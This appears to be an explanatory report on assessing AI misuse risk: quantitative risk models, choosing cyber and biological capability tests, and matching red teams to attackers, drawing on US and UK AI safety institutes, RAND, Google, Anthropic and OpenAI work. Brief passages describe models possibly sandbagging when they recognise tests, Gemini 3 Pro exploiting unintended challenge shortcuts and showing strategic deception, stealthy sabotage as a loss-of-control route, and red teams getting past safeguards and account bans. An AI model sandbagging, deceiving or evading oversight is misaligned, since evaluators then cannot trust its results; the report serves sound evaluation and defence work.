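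This makes the overall findings hard to use. The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. That may be true, but some of the apparent fall in risk may also come from the shape of the model's ranges. They were often narrower than the baseline's, and by the formula for μ, lowering b lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

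The five simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the people did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement may not reflect real consensus. They sometimes rated a model that could solve a harder task as less helpful than one that could not. This makes no sense, because under the terms of the question the first model could do everything the second could.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed these problems. Several of its authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so it is not an independent review, though it is frank. The paper points out that asking language models how dangerous language models are is circular, and that this problem could get worse if more capable models recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation. It also cautions against treating human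 experts' answers as the truth, because groups of experts differ from each other too.

Murray and colleagues reply that a language model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. One comparison on one scenario can't show that a model matches them.

### Benchmark scores and real ability

Using the mapping requires identifying the hardest task a model can solve, but models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system that Murray and colleagues found on BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, solved five of the 47 tasks. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added these ranks to get 113, then added 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, stopping at 14 because including 15 would have exceeded 113. They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although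 it had solved only two of those 14 and three far harder ones. They describe the procedure as imperfect, and it is unclear whether it makes the system look more or less dangerous than it was.

The two benchmarks also leave out much of what criminals do. Neither tests whether a model can deceive people, yet the largest estimated increase in risk from the AI of October 2025 was in the phishing scenario, in which amateurs trick employees by email. The language model's rationale was AI's known skill at writing personalised messages. That reasoning is sensible, but it relies mostly on general knowledge rather than on the benchmark score.

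Jackson and colleagues see this as a general problem. Most tests are designed to be repeatable and comparable between models, whereas a risk estimate needs to reflect opponents who adapt. They suggest that heavy use of expert judgement partly makes up for the tests' weakness. They want benchmarks made for particular scenarios, and trials that measure uplift.

Murray and colleagues agree that such trials would be better evidence where they are possible. But they point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, and that a trial can only test existing models.

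Even with a perfect measure of ability, the estimates would still assume that attackers have full use of the model, without safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues justify the first assumption on the grounds that people could still get past safeguards easily in 2025, and the second on the view that attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets full access. Without it, a developer with strong safeguards and one with none would get the same estimate for equally capable models.

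### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying probabilities gives a reliable estimate only if each one takes the others into account. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so a gang that succeeds at the first task with the model's help is more likely to succeed at the second. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. But modelling every link would be laborious, because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

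Murray and colleagues partly account for the connection between steps. They ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and given a certain level of AI ability. If experts really think this way, their estimates already include much of the connection. The simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, so it doesn't mix an optimist's figures with a pessimist's.

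The method still leaves out some links between factors, an acknowledged limitation. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them, but the method estimates the chance of success and the number of attackers separately. When two factors tend to be high together, the average of their product is greater than the product of their averages, so leaving out this link probably makes the estimate too low.

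Some of the researchers behind the workshop paper proposed an alternative earlier in 2026. Jackson and colleagues describe it as using a network of causes, including defences, rather than detailed attack chains to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit that matters to regulators. The network makes causal links explicit, but each added cause can greatly increase the number of probabilities to estimate, and the standard form cannot represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

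### Events without a record

Ransomware is common enough to provide some statistics, but the method has less data for rarer events. If nobody has ever attempted a certain attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and asking by what factor AI would multiply it makes no sense. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant. They also say that attacks nobody has thought of would need a completely different approach.

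Extreme outcomes of familiar attacks are also hard to estimate. In some kinds of crime, a handful of disasters account for much of the total damage. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, and people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes their totals too low and recommend modelling disasters separately. They chose scenarios with historical precedents partly because they were looking only a year ahead, and wholly new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk in that time. That argument is weaker for biological weapons, where the main concern is an event with almost no precedent. They believe the method would also work for biological weapons, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

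The lack of a record also makes the estimates hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes these AI risk models describe have not happened, and that the models are meant to help prevent them. As criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to find recent attacks that did not use AI and could serve as a baseline.

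Parts of a model can still be tested. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before uplift trials on hacking tasks, then compare them with the results. One of their scenarios also predicts a rise in ransomware attacks per gang, large enough for security companies to notice, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The absence of such a rise would count against the model, but a rise would be weaker evidence for it, because AI ability and criminal habits are both changing and the cause would be hard to identify.

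### Numbers or ratings

Many risk assessments use words such as "low", "significant" or "severe" instead of numbers. Murray and colleagues object that such ratings are almost impossible to prove wrong. If a developer predicts a "significant" increase in cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit, whereas a prediction of a tenfold increase can be disproved. Numbers also show exactly where experts disagree, and they can be compared with a fixed limit. For example, US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

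The argument for ratings is that they avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, and Jackson and colleagues warn of a false sense of accuracy and of results that depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Coarser judgements may be more stable and easier to understand. A precise figure is also of limited use to a company that has not decided how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies on how well they define this level of risk, and all scored below 25%.

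Murray and colleagues describe a middle course, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, which places likelihood and harm in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. The bands seem about as precise as the evidence allows, since people and a language model could differ more than tenfold on the same ransomware scenario. A band is also specific enough to be proven wrong, which answers the main objection to describing risk in words.

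More detailed estimates can still help decide what to do first. Two models may produce different estimates of the dollars lost but identify the same defence as preventing the most damage. Jackson and colleagues are more cautious about using the totals to decide whether a system is safe. Any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many such estimates may in effect be lower bounds. They can therefore be a good reason to add safeguards when they are high, but are a poor reason to leave them out when they are low.

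## How a threat profile becomes a list of test tasks

Murray and colleagues had to estimate the risk of ransomware from hacking puzzles that others had designed for other purposes. A developer with its own threat profiles can choose tests to match them. In the hospital gang's profile, the chain of tasks runs from choosing a target to collecting the money. The developer has to decide which of these tasks to test, and what to substitute for those nobody can safely or legally carry out.

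### Why testers leave out most of the chain

Testers can rarely run the whole attack, though that would be the most informative test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that imitating an attacker realistically may be too dangerous or unethical, for instance if it means making a volatile substance or hurting real people. Testers may also lack the attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and weapons experts often guard what they know.

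Much of the attack chain isn't worth testing because the model makes little difference to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, advises looking for the stages where AI help would be necessary or a large advantage, including bottlenecks that hold attackers back today.

Multiplying the chances of each step, as in the previous section, shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the gang's chances of completing them are 90%, 90% and 10%. The attack then succeeds about 8% of the time. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to 9%, while a model that raises the hard step from 10% to 50% raises it to about 40%. Evaluators who can afford only one good test should therefore test the hard step.

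However, once a model makes the hard step easy, something else will become the gang's bottleneck, and the developer will need a different test. A state has different bottlenecks from a gang, so the same ability may need separate tests for the two profiles.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Appendix C of the misuse guideline, which NIST added in the January 2025 draft, lists kinds of tests and what one can conclude from them. It includes five ways a test can relate to the misuse it stands for.

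| Relationship to the misuse | Example | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match: essentially the task an attacker would face | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | It can probably do the harmful task | It probably cannot do the harmful task |
| Safe proxy: a harmless version that requires the same abilities | Helping someone make a safe substitute for a dangerous biological agent | It could probably help with the dangerous version | It probably could not help with the dangerous version |
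| Subtask: one step of the chain | Helping novices with an especially difficult laboratory step | It can help with this step, but perhaps not with the others | It is unlikely to manage the whole chain |
| Similar skills: a different task that draws on related abilities | Ordinary use of a model in biology laboratories | Some evidence of danger, depending on how similar the tasks are | Some evidence of safety, depending on how similar the tasks are |
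| Simpler task: something much easier than the misuse | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Very little about the harmful task | Strong evidence that it cannot do the harmful task |

The examples come from the institute, which mostly discusses what to infer from poor results on subtasks, similar skills and simpler tasks. The other entries follow from its descriptions.

Test tasks that closely match the real threat are easiest to find in cybersecurity, because companies can legally pay people to attack their networks. There is no legal equivalent for releasing a pathogen, so biologists rely on safe proxies and weaker evidence. The value of a safe proxy depends on the judgement that it is as hard as the dangerous task, which nobody can check without attempting that task. A proxy may also remove a practical barrier, such as the need to obtain controlled materials.

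Some tests only draw on skills similar to those the threat requires. The institute would accept a distant similarity only where a large error is tolerable, such as when setting a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Such tests are more useful for comparing models. If people have used an older model for years and rarely misused it, a new model with about the same scores is less worrying than the scores alone might suggest.

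A model's failure on a subtask or simpler task is much more informative than its success. A model that can't find a flaw in ten lines of code is very unlikely to find one in an operating system, but a model that can may still fail on the operating system. Since most affordable tests use subtasks or simpler tasks, they are better at showing that a weak model is safe than that a strong one is dangerous. Once models start to pass, these tests no longer provide reassurance, and developers have to pay for better evidence.

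Even a failed subtask can mislead evaluators. Human experts usually decide which tasks are easier, but those tasks may not be easier for models. The Codex system in the previous section solved three of the harder BountyBench tasks while failing most of the easy ones. The attacker may also have another way to do the step. If the model negotiates badly, the gang can negotiate for itself and still use the model to get into the network. Failing a subtask is therefore strong evidence that a model can't carry out a fully automated attack, but weaker evidence that it can't usefully assist an attacker. The institute thinks that when the work doesn't divide cleanly between person and model, only a trial of the two together gives a directly meaningful result.

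### Starting with cheap tests

In Practice 4.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers start with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, developers run more costly and precise tests. The cheapest tests are usually written questions with known answers. More realistic tests give the model a computer to work on, or have a person follow its instructions in a laboratory. The institute also wants developers to repeat their evaluations during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product.

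The quick tests should be easy enough that any dangerous model would pass them, even if many harmless models pass too. Some unnecessary further testing of harmless models is better than having a dangerous model fail, because the developer may then stop testing it.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes several levels of testing for CBRN weapons risk. Google used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry to test knowledge it considers necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It also asked the model open-ended questions and had experts work through detailed scenarios, comparing the model's help with what they could find on the web. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on one set of multiple-choice questions. In the more demanding tests, its answers were generally accurate but offered little that was new and lacked the detail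 an attacker with few resources would need. Google concluded that the model would not help such attackers enough to cause additional severe harm, though the multiple-choice scores alone might have raised more concern.

Amazon also tested for cyberattack capabilities at more than one level. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes knowledge tests, the 40 puzzles of Cybench, and expert red-teaming in realistic environments. On Cybench, Nova 2.0 Lite improved by 7.5% on its predecessor, Nova 1.0 Pro, which would be three puzzles if the figure is in percentage points. Most of the improvement was on easy or very easy puzzles. Amazon wants to prevent a model from making attacks much easier for malicious people to begin, and solving a few more easy puzzles is weak evidence of whether Nova 2.0 Lite would do that.

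### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model's failure on a test is evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. The institute recommends that testers adjust their prompts, build software around the model to help it use tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data). If attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities if it saw them during training and remembers the answers, so the institute asks developers to avoid overlap between training and test data and to measure how much remains.

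The number of attempts allowed strongly affects whether a model solves a test task. In its cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any of them succeeded. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is about 10% with 10 attempts and about 87% with 200, by the same formula as for several paths to one goal. Counting this way overstates the danger from an attacker who has only one chance.

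Testers cannot be sure they have found a model's best performance, and a model may even do badly on purpose. The CBRN assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If a model could recognise a test and hold back, testers could learn very little from its failures, and cheap tests would lose their main advantage.

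### Recording what each test stands for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to record the tasks they used for each threat profile, the results, and a representative part of the test data. It also wants them to describe each method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and to analyse how the tasks relate to the abilities tested and the misuse they are worried about, including what remains uncertain.

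For the hospital gang, this analysis might explain that the tests use a practice network in place of the hospital's, without the hospital's staff and their habits, and that no test covers negotiation. Unlike a bare list of benchmark scores, this would show readers that a good result applies to the break-in but not to the extortion.

In their review of company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues describe how one developer tried to link harms to abilities. One harm is a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. The matching ability is reliably solving complex "capture-the-flag" challenges at a professional level. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a practice system and finds a hidden piece of text, the flag. Stelling and colleagues found the indicators clear and measurable, but wanted the developer, which had offered them only as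 examples, to commit to using them. The link between this harm and this ability is also fairly loose. Solving the challenges takes similar skills to breaking into a company, so success would be a reason to test further but would not show that the model could do the whole job.

### From 12,000 cases to 50 challenges

Google DeepMind has published a more detailed example. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into seven stages, taken from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation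 by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

To choose which attacks to include, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of major incidents. They picked seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, because these were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. Their main source on AI misuse was the activity of known hacking groups on Google's Gemini models, which would not show what attackers do with models they download and run themselves. The data also reflects what older models could do, so it may understate how much newer ones would help at some stages of an attack.

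To find the costly stages, Rodriguez and colleagues used records of real break-ins from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. Still, these two sources give them a better reason to choose a test than its availability or familiarity.

The tests were 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI. Each challenge tested at least one skill identified as a bottleneck. Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, was unlikely to have seen them in training. The model had up to 30 turns per challenge and could enter one command per turn.

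It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The results also varied by skill:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect the skills attackers need to stay hidden. Their results support this, because a developer who tested only exploitation would have seen only the model's weakest skill. But they suggest that the model did better at avoiding detection partly because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the form of the challenges more than how useful the model would be to a real attacker.

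They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that current AI mainly increases the speed and scale of attacks. The model's failures support the first conclusion fairly well. The second needs other evidence, such as the record of past misuse, because the share of puzzles a model solves is little help in estimating how quickly or how often attackers could strike. The framework includes measures of time and of how easily a model can repeat a task against many targets, but the results are mostly success rates.

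### What later models scored

Many of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures happened because it made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that wasn't working. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, which also used tests from Pattern Labs, reported in July 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at changing its approach after a failure.

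Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the 12 hard challenges, Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The later models used a different setup that let them search the web, so their scores are not exactly comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but the rise from one to 11 is too large to attribute to the change in setup alone.

Google had expected its models to outgrow these challenges, which mostly test single steps, and had developed harder ones with the same outside company. The new challenges simulate whole attacks with several stages. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, although it could do nearly all of the hardest individual steps in the old set. Success on individual steps can therefore be weak evidence that a model can complete a whole attack.

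That zero is now a poor guide to what the best models can do, since Google has released stronger ones. According to its model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro set off the same early warning for cyberattacks as Gemini 3 Pro but did not reach the level of help to attackers that Google considers critical.

### Where the tests and the harms come apart

Capture-the-flag challenges are popular partly because a computer can grade them by checking whether the model found the flag. Tasks such as choosing a victim who will pay, or persuading one to pay, have no flag to check, so developers may leave them out even when they matter to the crime. Automatic grading can also give credit for solutions the test's designers did not intend. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 hard challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made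 the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved.

Convenience can shape a test in other ways. To measure whether Gemini 3 Pro could automate AI research, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks, but left out two because they require internet access. Google argues that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with low scores is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Leaving out two tasks probably makes little difference while scores are low, but if they rose high enough, Google would need to know much more about the work that RE-Bench doesn't cover.

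A test that models nearly always pass is saturated, and it can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Google stopped using its other cyber tests because they added little to the 50 challenges, and the hard part of that set was almost saturated by November 2025. Harder tests solve this problem but make progress difficult to track. A model that scores 11 out of 12 on single steps and zero out of 13 on whole attacks could become considerably more dangerous without either score changing much, because neither test measures the abilities in between.

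Some harms have no test task. Google says that its newer challenges cover all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues chose, so the original 50 evidently missed some of them. Google and Anthropic both used Pattern Labs, which may make their results easier to compare, but a gap in Pattern Labs' challenges could affect both developers. Developers can find such gaps by looking at what people do with models already in use, and the institute recommends comparing test results with this evidence. If criminals are getting help with something that no test covers, the list needs a task for it.

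This is harder for loss of control, where there may be no attacker's chain of tasks to divide up. Google instead considers what a model would need to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, and concludes that it would need a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to avoid detection as well as the best humans can. A similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 challenges testing the first ability and one of four testing the second. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked these two abilities.

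That argument holds only if testers drew out the model's best performance and Google is right about which capabilities a model needs for serious sabotage. A model that is bad at hiding its actions might still seriously sabotage a company that hardly monitors its AI agents, so a low score on the stealth tests would not show that such a company is safe.

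## How a red team is matched to the attacker it stands for

A model may be able to do most of the steps in an attack but still be of little use to the attacker if the finished product refuses to help. Developers test for this by having a red team try to misuse the product. In Practice 4.2 of its misuse guideline, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends checking whether an "adequately resourced" team can reach a goal that the developer set beforehand. What counts as adequate depends on the attacker in the threat profile.

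### From the profile to the team

A developer with a good threat profile has already made many of the decisions an exercise requires. The table applies the institute's recommendations to the gang that wants to extort money from a hospital. The entries for the gang are illustrative.

| Decision | The institute's recommendation | For the hospital gang |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A clearly defined misuse, or a proxy task that is at least as easy | Break into a practice network with the product's help |
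| Measure of success | A performance metric, with incentives for the team to do well | The number of steps completed, with a bonus for each |
| Members | People able to succeed at the task | People with at least the gang's computer skills |
| Time and money | Comparable to the attacker's, as far as possible | Several weeks and a similar budget |
| Knowledge | At least as much as an attacker could get | Everything public about the product and its safeguards |
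| Access | Every level that an attacker might have | A customer account, plus the weights if the developer will publish them |

A defined goal makes both the red team's success and its failure informative. A team told only to look for problems will probably find some, but they may be of no use to the attacker it stands for. If it finds none, nobody can say exactly what it was unable to do.

A proxy task has to be at least as easy as the real harm, counting any difficulty the safeguards add. Otherwise the team may fail where the gang would succeed, for example because the practice network has better defences than most hospitals. If a harmless proxy doesn't look dangerous, the safeguards may not react to it, and the team's success then shows little about how the safeguards would handle the real request.

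For the team itself, the institute lists expertise in the field, independence from the developer, diverse perspectives and no conflicting incentives. A skilled employee whose bonus depends on an early release would still be a poor choice. In joint comments with Data & Society on the first draft, CDT (2024) asked for subject experts and realistic deployment settings, and the January 2025 text includes both. CDT also wanted developers to teach red teams the common ways around safeguards. The institute doesn't recommend training, but it wants the team to know at least as much about the model as an attacker could. If the team lacks information about how the safeguards work, the developer should say so.

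Red-teamers also need permission, because terms of service tend to forbid what they have to do. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect people doing security research in good faith. A criminal can ignore the terms, so a tester who has to worry about a lawsuit is at a disadvantage. The institute suggests that developers waive both the terms and legal liability.

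### Why a weak team gives false comfort

*AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares red-teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars would give its team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone persuading an employee to open the vault would give its team personnel files. Lockpicks wouldn't help the second team and might make the staff suspicious. If a team's tools and methods don't match the threat, its failure to open the vault may give the bank a false sense of security.

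The weaker a red team is than the attacker, the less its failure to find a hole should reassure the developer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have a hole the gang could use. If there is one, a team as good as the gang would find it 80% of the time, and a weak team 20% of the time. The developer should lower its estimate to about 17% if the good team finds nothing, but only to about 44% if the weak team finds nothing. Both teams would report that they tried and failed, so a reader who doesn't know how good the team was can't tell which estimate to adopt.

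A weak team's success, on the other hand, is very informative. If amateurs can get dangerous help from a product in an afternoon, the gang can too. A developer that expects the safeguards to fail might therefore start with a cheap team, much as it would start with cheap capability tests. It needs the expensive team when it wants to claim that the safeguards work.

Judging the gang by its own skills may also underestimate it, because someone else may publish or sell a way around the safeguards that the gang only has to find and use. The institute asks developers to consider what might become public, whether they would hear of it before everyone else, and how quickly they could fix the problem.

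### Making up the difference

A developer can often hire people more skilled than a lone amateur, but not a team equal to a state's best hackers with years to work. When the team falls short of the attacker, the institute suggests giving it extra resources or making its task easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. If the gang might spend six months attacking a hospital and the team has three weeks, the developer could let the team start from inside the practice network.

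This help makes a failure more convincing but a success harder to interpret. A team that succeeds with a model without safeguards has shown only that the model is capable. The institute therefore recommends finding the minimum access, if any, that allows the team to reach its goal. A success that requires access no customer will have is much less alarming than one that requires only an ordinary account. The institute also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished application.

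Developers can also build in a margin of safety by testing under conditions more favourable to the attacker than they expect in reality. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a detailed hypothetical safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

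In one threat model, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red team members must be more competent than such novices on average, with competitive resources and good incentives. Experts on the threat write a list of harmful requests, and each member tries to get the product to fulfil as many as possible. The developer scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

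Account bans are hard to include in red-teaming because a team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time testing everything else. In the example, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells team members when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get around the checks on new customers.

The developer then compares the extra time with how long novices would persist. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the product's help would save, a novice has little reason to bother. In less obvious cases, the developer estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how many novices would do that much work. The final figure is the risk with the product minus the risk without it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as a way to connect red-team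 results to release decisions, which a count of successful attacks doesn't do.

The margin comes from making several of these assumptions cautious. The developer uses a red team more capable than the attacker and tests safeguards no stronger than the ones customers will face. It also estimates the risk a month ahead, assuming it needs a month to correct a problem, and allows for the safeguards suddenly failing during that month. These precautions strengthen the argument, but the total margin is hard to estimate, and one badly wrong assumption could eliminate it. The example also relies on the attacker being a novice. People more competent than novices are fairly easy to find, but a developer worried about a state would have to get its margin some other way, such as by giving the team more access.

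A red team that is better than the attacker can still miss things because it has so few people. If each of ten red-teamers has a 2% chance of finding a particular hole, and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 18%. Among 500 attackers with the same 2% chance, someone almost certainly will. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, monitor social media and black markets for new methods, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit.

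### RAND's exercise on biological attacks

RAND's best-known exercise in this area shows how much a team's make-up can affect the result. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan such an attack. Each team of three played one of four malicious groups: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with regional aims, or a private military company. A written scenario set out the group's aims and resources.

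Twelve teams formed the main comparison. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology, and someone with experience with language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for at most 80 hours.

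Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan, met for two days to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and scored it again. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). This suits an attack that needs both parts to work, because a plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

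The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 that was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

With only 12 teams, the exercise could easily have missed a real effect. Its published scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so the models might have made the plans considerably worse or improved them by most of a point. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that RAND concluded such models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. RAND's report is more careful in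 places, and states that the study did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

RAND also ran three extra teams on the third scenario. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The other team was very experienced with language models and got the highest score. Three teams with the same scenario and the same model, LLM B, scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

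Only four experts judged the top-scoring plan, and they didn't go through the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have dropped the team out of first place. Its members' skill with language models doesn't seem to explain the score, since RAND attributes their biological score mainly to diligent reading of published research.

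The two inexperienced teams scored low, but RAND had no similar team without a model to compare them with, so their scores don't show that the models were useless to them. This gap matters because in many threat models, AI is expected to help attackers with little expertise the most.

Mouton and colleagues offer three possible reasons for finding no difference. The teams may not have known enough to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have prevented realistic planning, or planning such an attack may be very hard. They note that either of the first two could have hidden a real danger. Some of the rules seem likely to have made the teams weaker than a determined group. The teams could use only English-language sources, could not use printed material or the dark web, and had 80 hours, which is just two weeks of full-time work.

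The models' safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to ordinary web searches. Their scores therefore reflect the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. This is a good reason to test at several levels of access.

### What to settle before testing starts

OpenAI, UK AISI and CSET all recommend deciding certain things before an exercise, but they start from different places.

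*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that starts with what the company doesn't yet know about a model. OpenAI's staff choose areas to test, ideally with a question about who might be harmed, by whom and how. They then recruit outside experts, decide which version of the model to give them, and write instructions for testing and reporting.

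UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) asks developers to first turn a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. The requirement should preferably name the attackers and state any assumptions. The developer next describes its safeguards, and only then collects evidence that they are sufficient.

CSET treats the threat model as the basis for every other choice, including which software testers use. Its threat model covers the AI system, its weaknesses, the people involved and the resulting harm. It sets the limits of the exercise and defines when an answer counts as harmful.

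| Guidance | Settled first | Treatment of the attacker | What results are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | A goal and a measure of success | Compared with the team on skill, time and resources | The measure of success |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Open questions and areas to test | Part of the questions and threat models that guide testers | Existing policies, or new ones if none applies |
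| UK AISI | A requirement for the safeguards | Preferably named in the requirement | The requirement |
| CSET | A threat model | Part of the setting in which harm occurs | The threat model's definition of harm |

The differences matter most when the results are interpreted. Under UK AISI's approach, the evidence either supports the requirement or doesn't, whereas under OpenAI's, staff may discover that no policy covers what the testers found and have to decide whether it is a problem. This is reasonable for a new kind of product whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it lets the company decide how much a finding matters after seeing it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teaming needs to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

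OpenAI also has to compromise when it chooses which version of a model to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do at that stage, but further training may make the findings obsolete. Red teamers can see exactly what attackers face if they test the released product, but by then attackers are already using it. A developer who wants to know before release whether the safeguards work has to test something close to the final version, which leaves less time to fix what the team finds.

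### A set goal or free exploration

All of this planning assumes that the developer knows which attacker to imitate. Some red-teaming instead looks for dangers that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions for this. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for example, found that the model sometimes unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A team imitating a gang that wanted to break into a network would have had little reason to report this.

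Mouton and colleagues defend this freedom even for weapons. Real attacks have often differed from what experts predicted, and a highly standardised exercise could lead to defences that work only against the attacks on the list. They prefer to keep adding scenarios and varying the people who play the attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for even more freedom. It describes red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, in which the team should also question the assumptions behind a design and how an organisation governs its AI. On that view, a red team should question the threat profile too.

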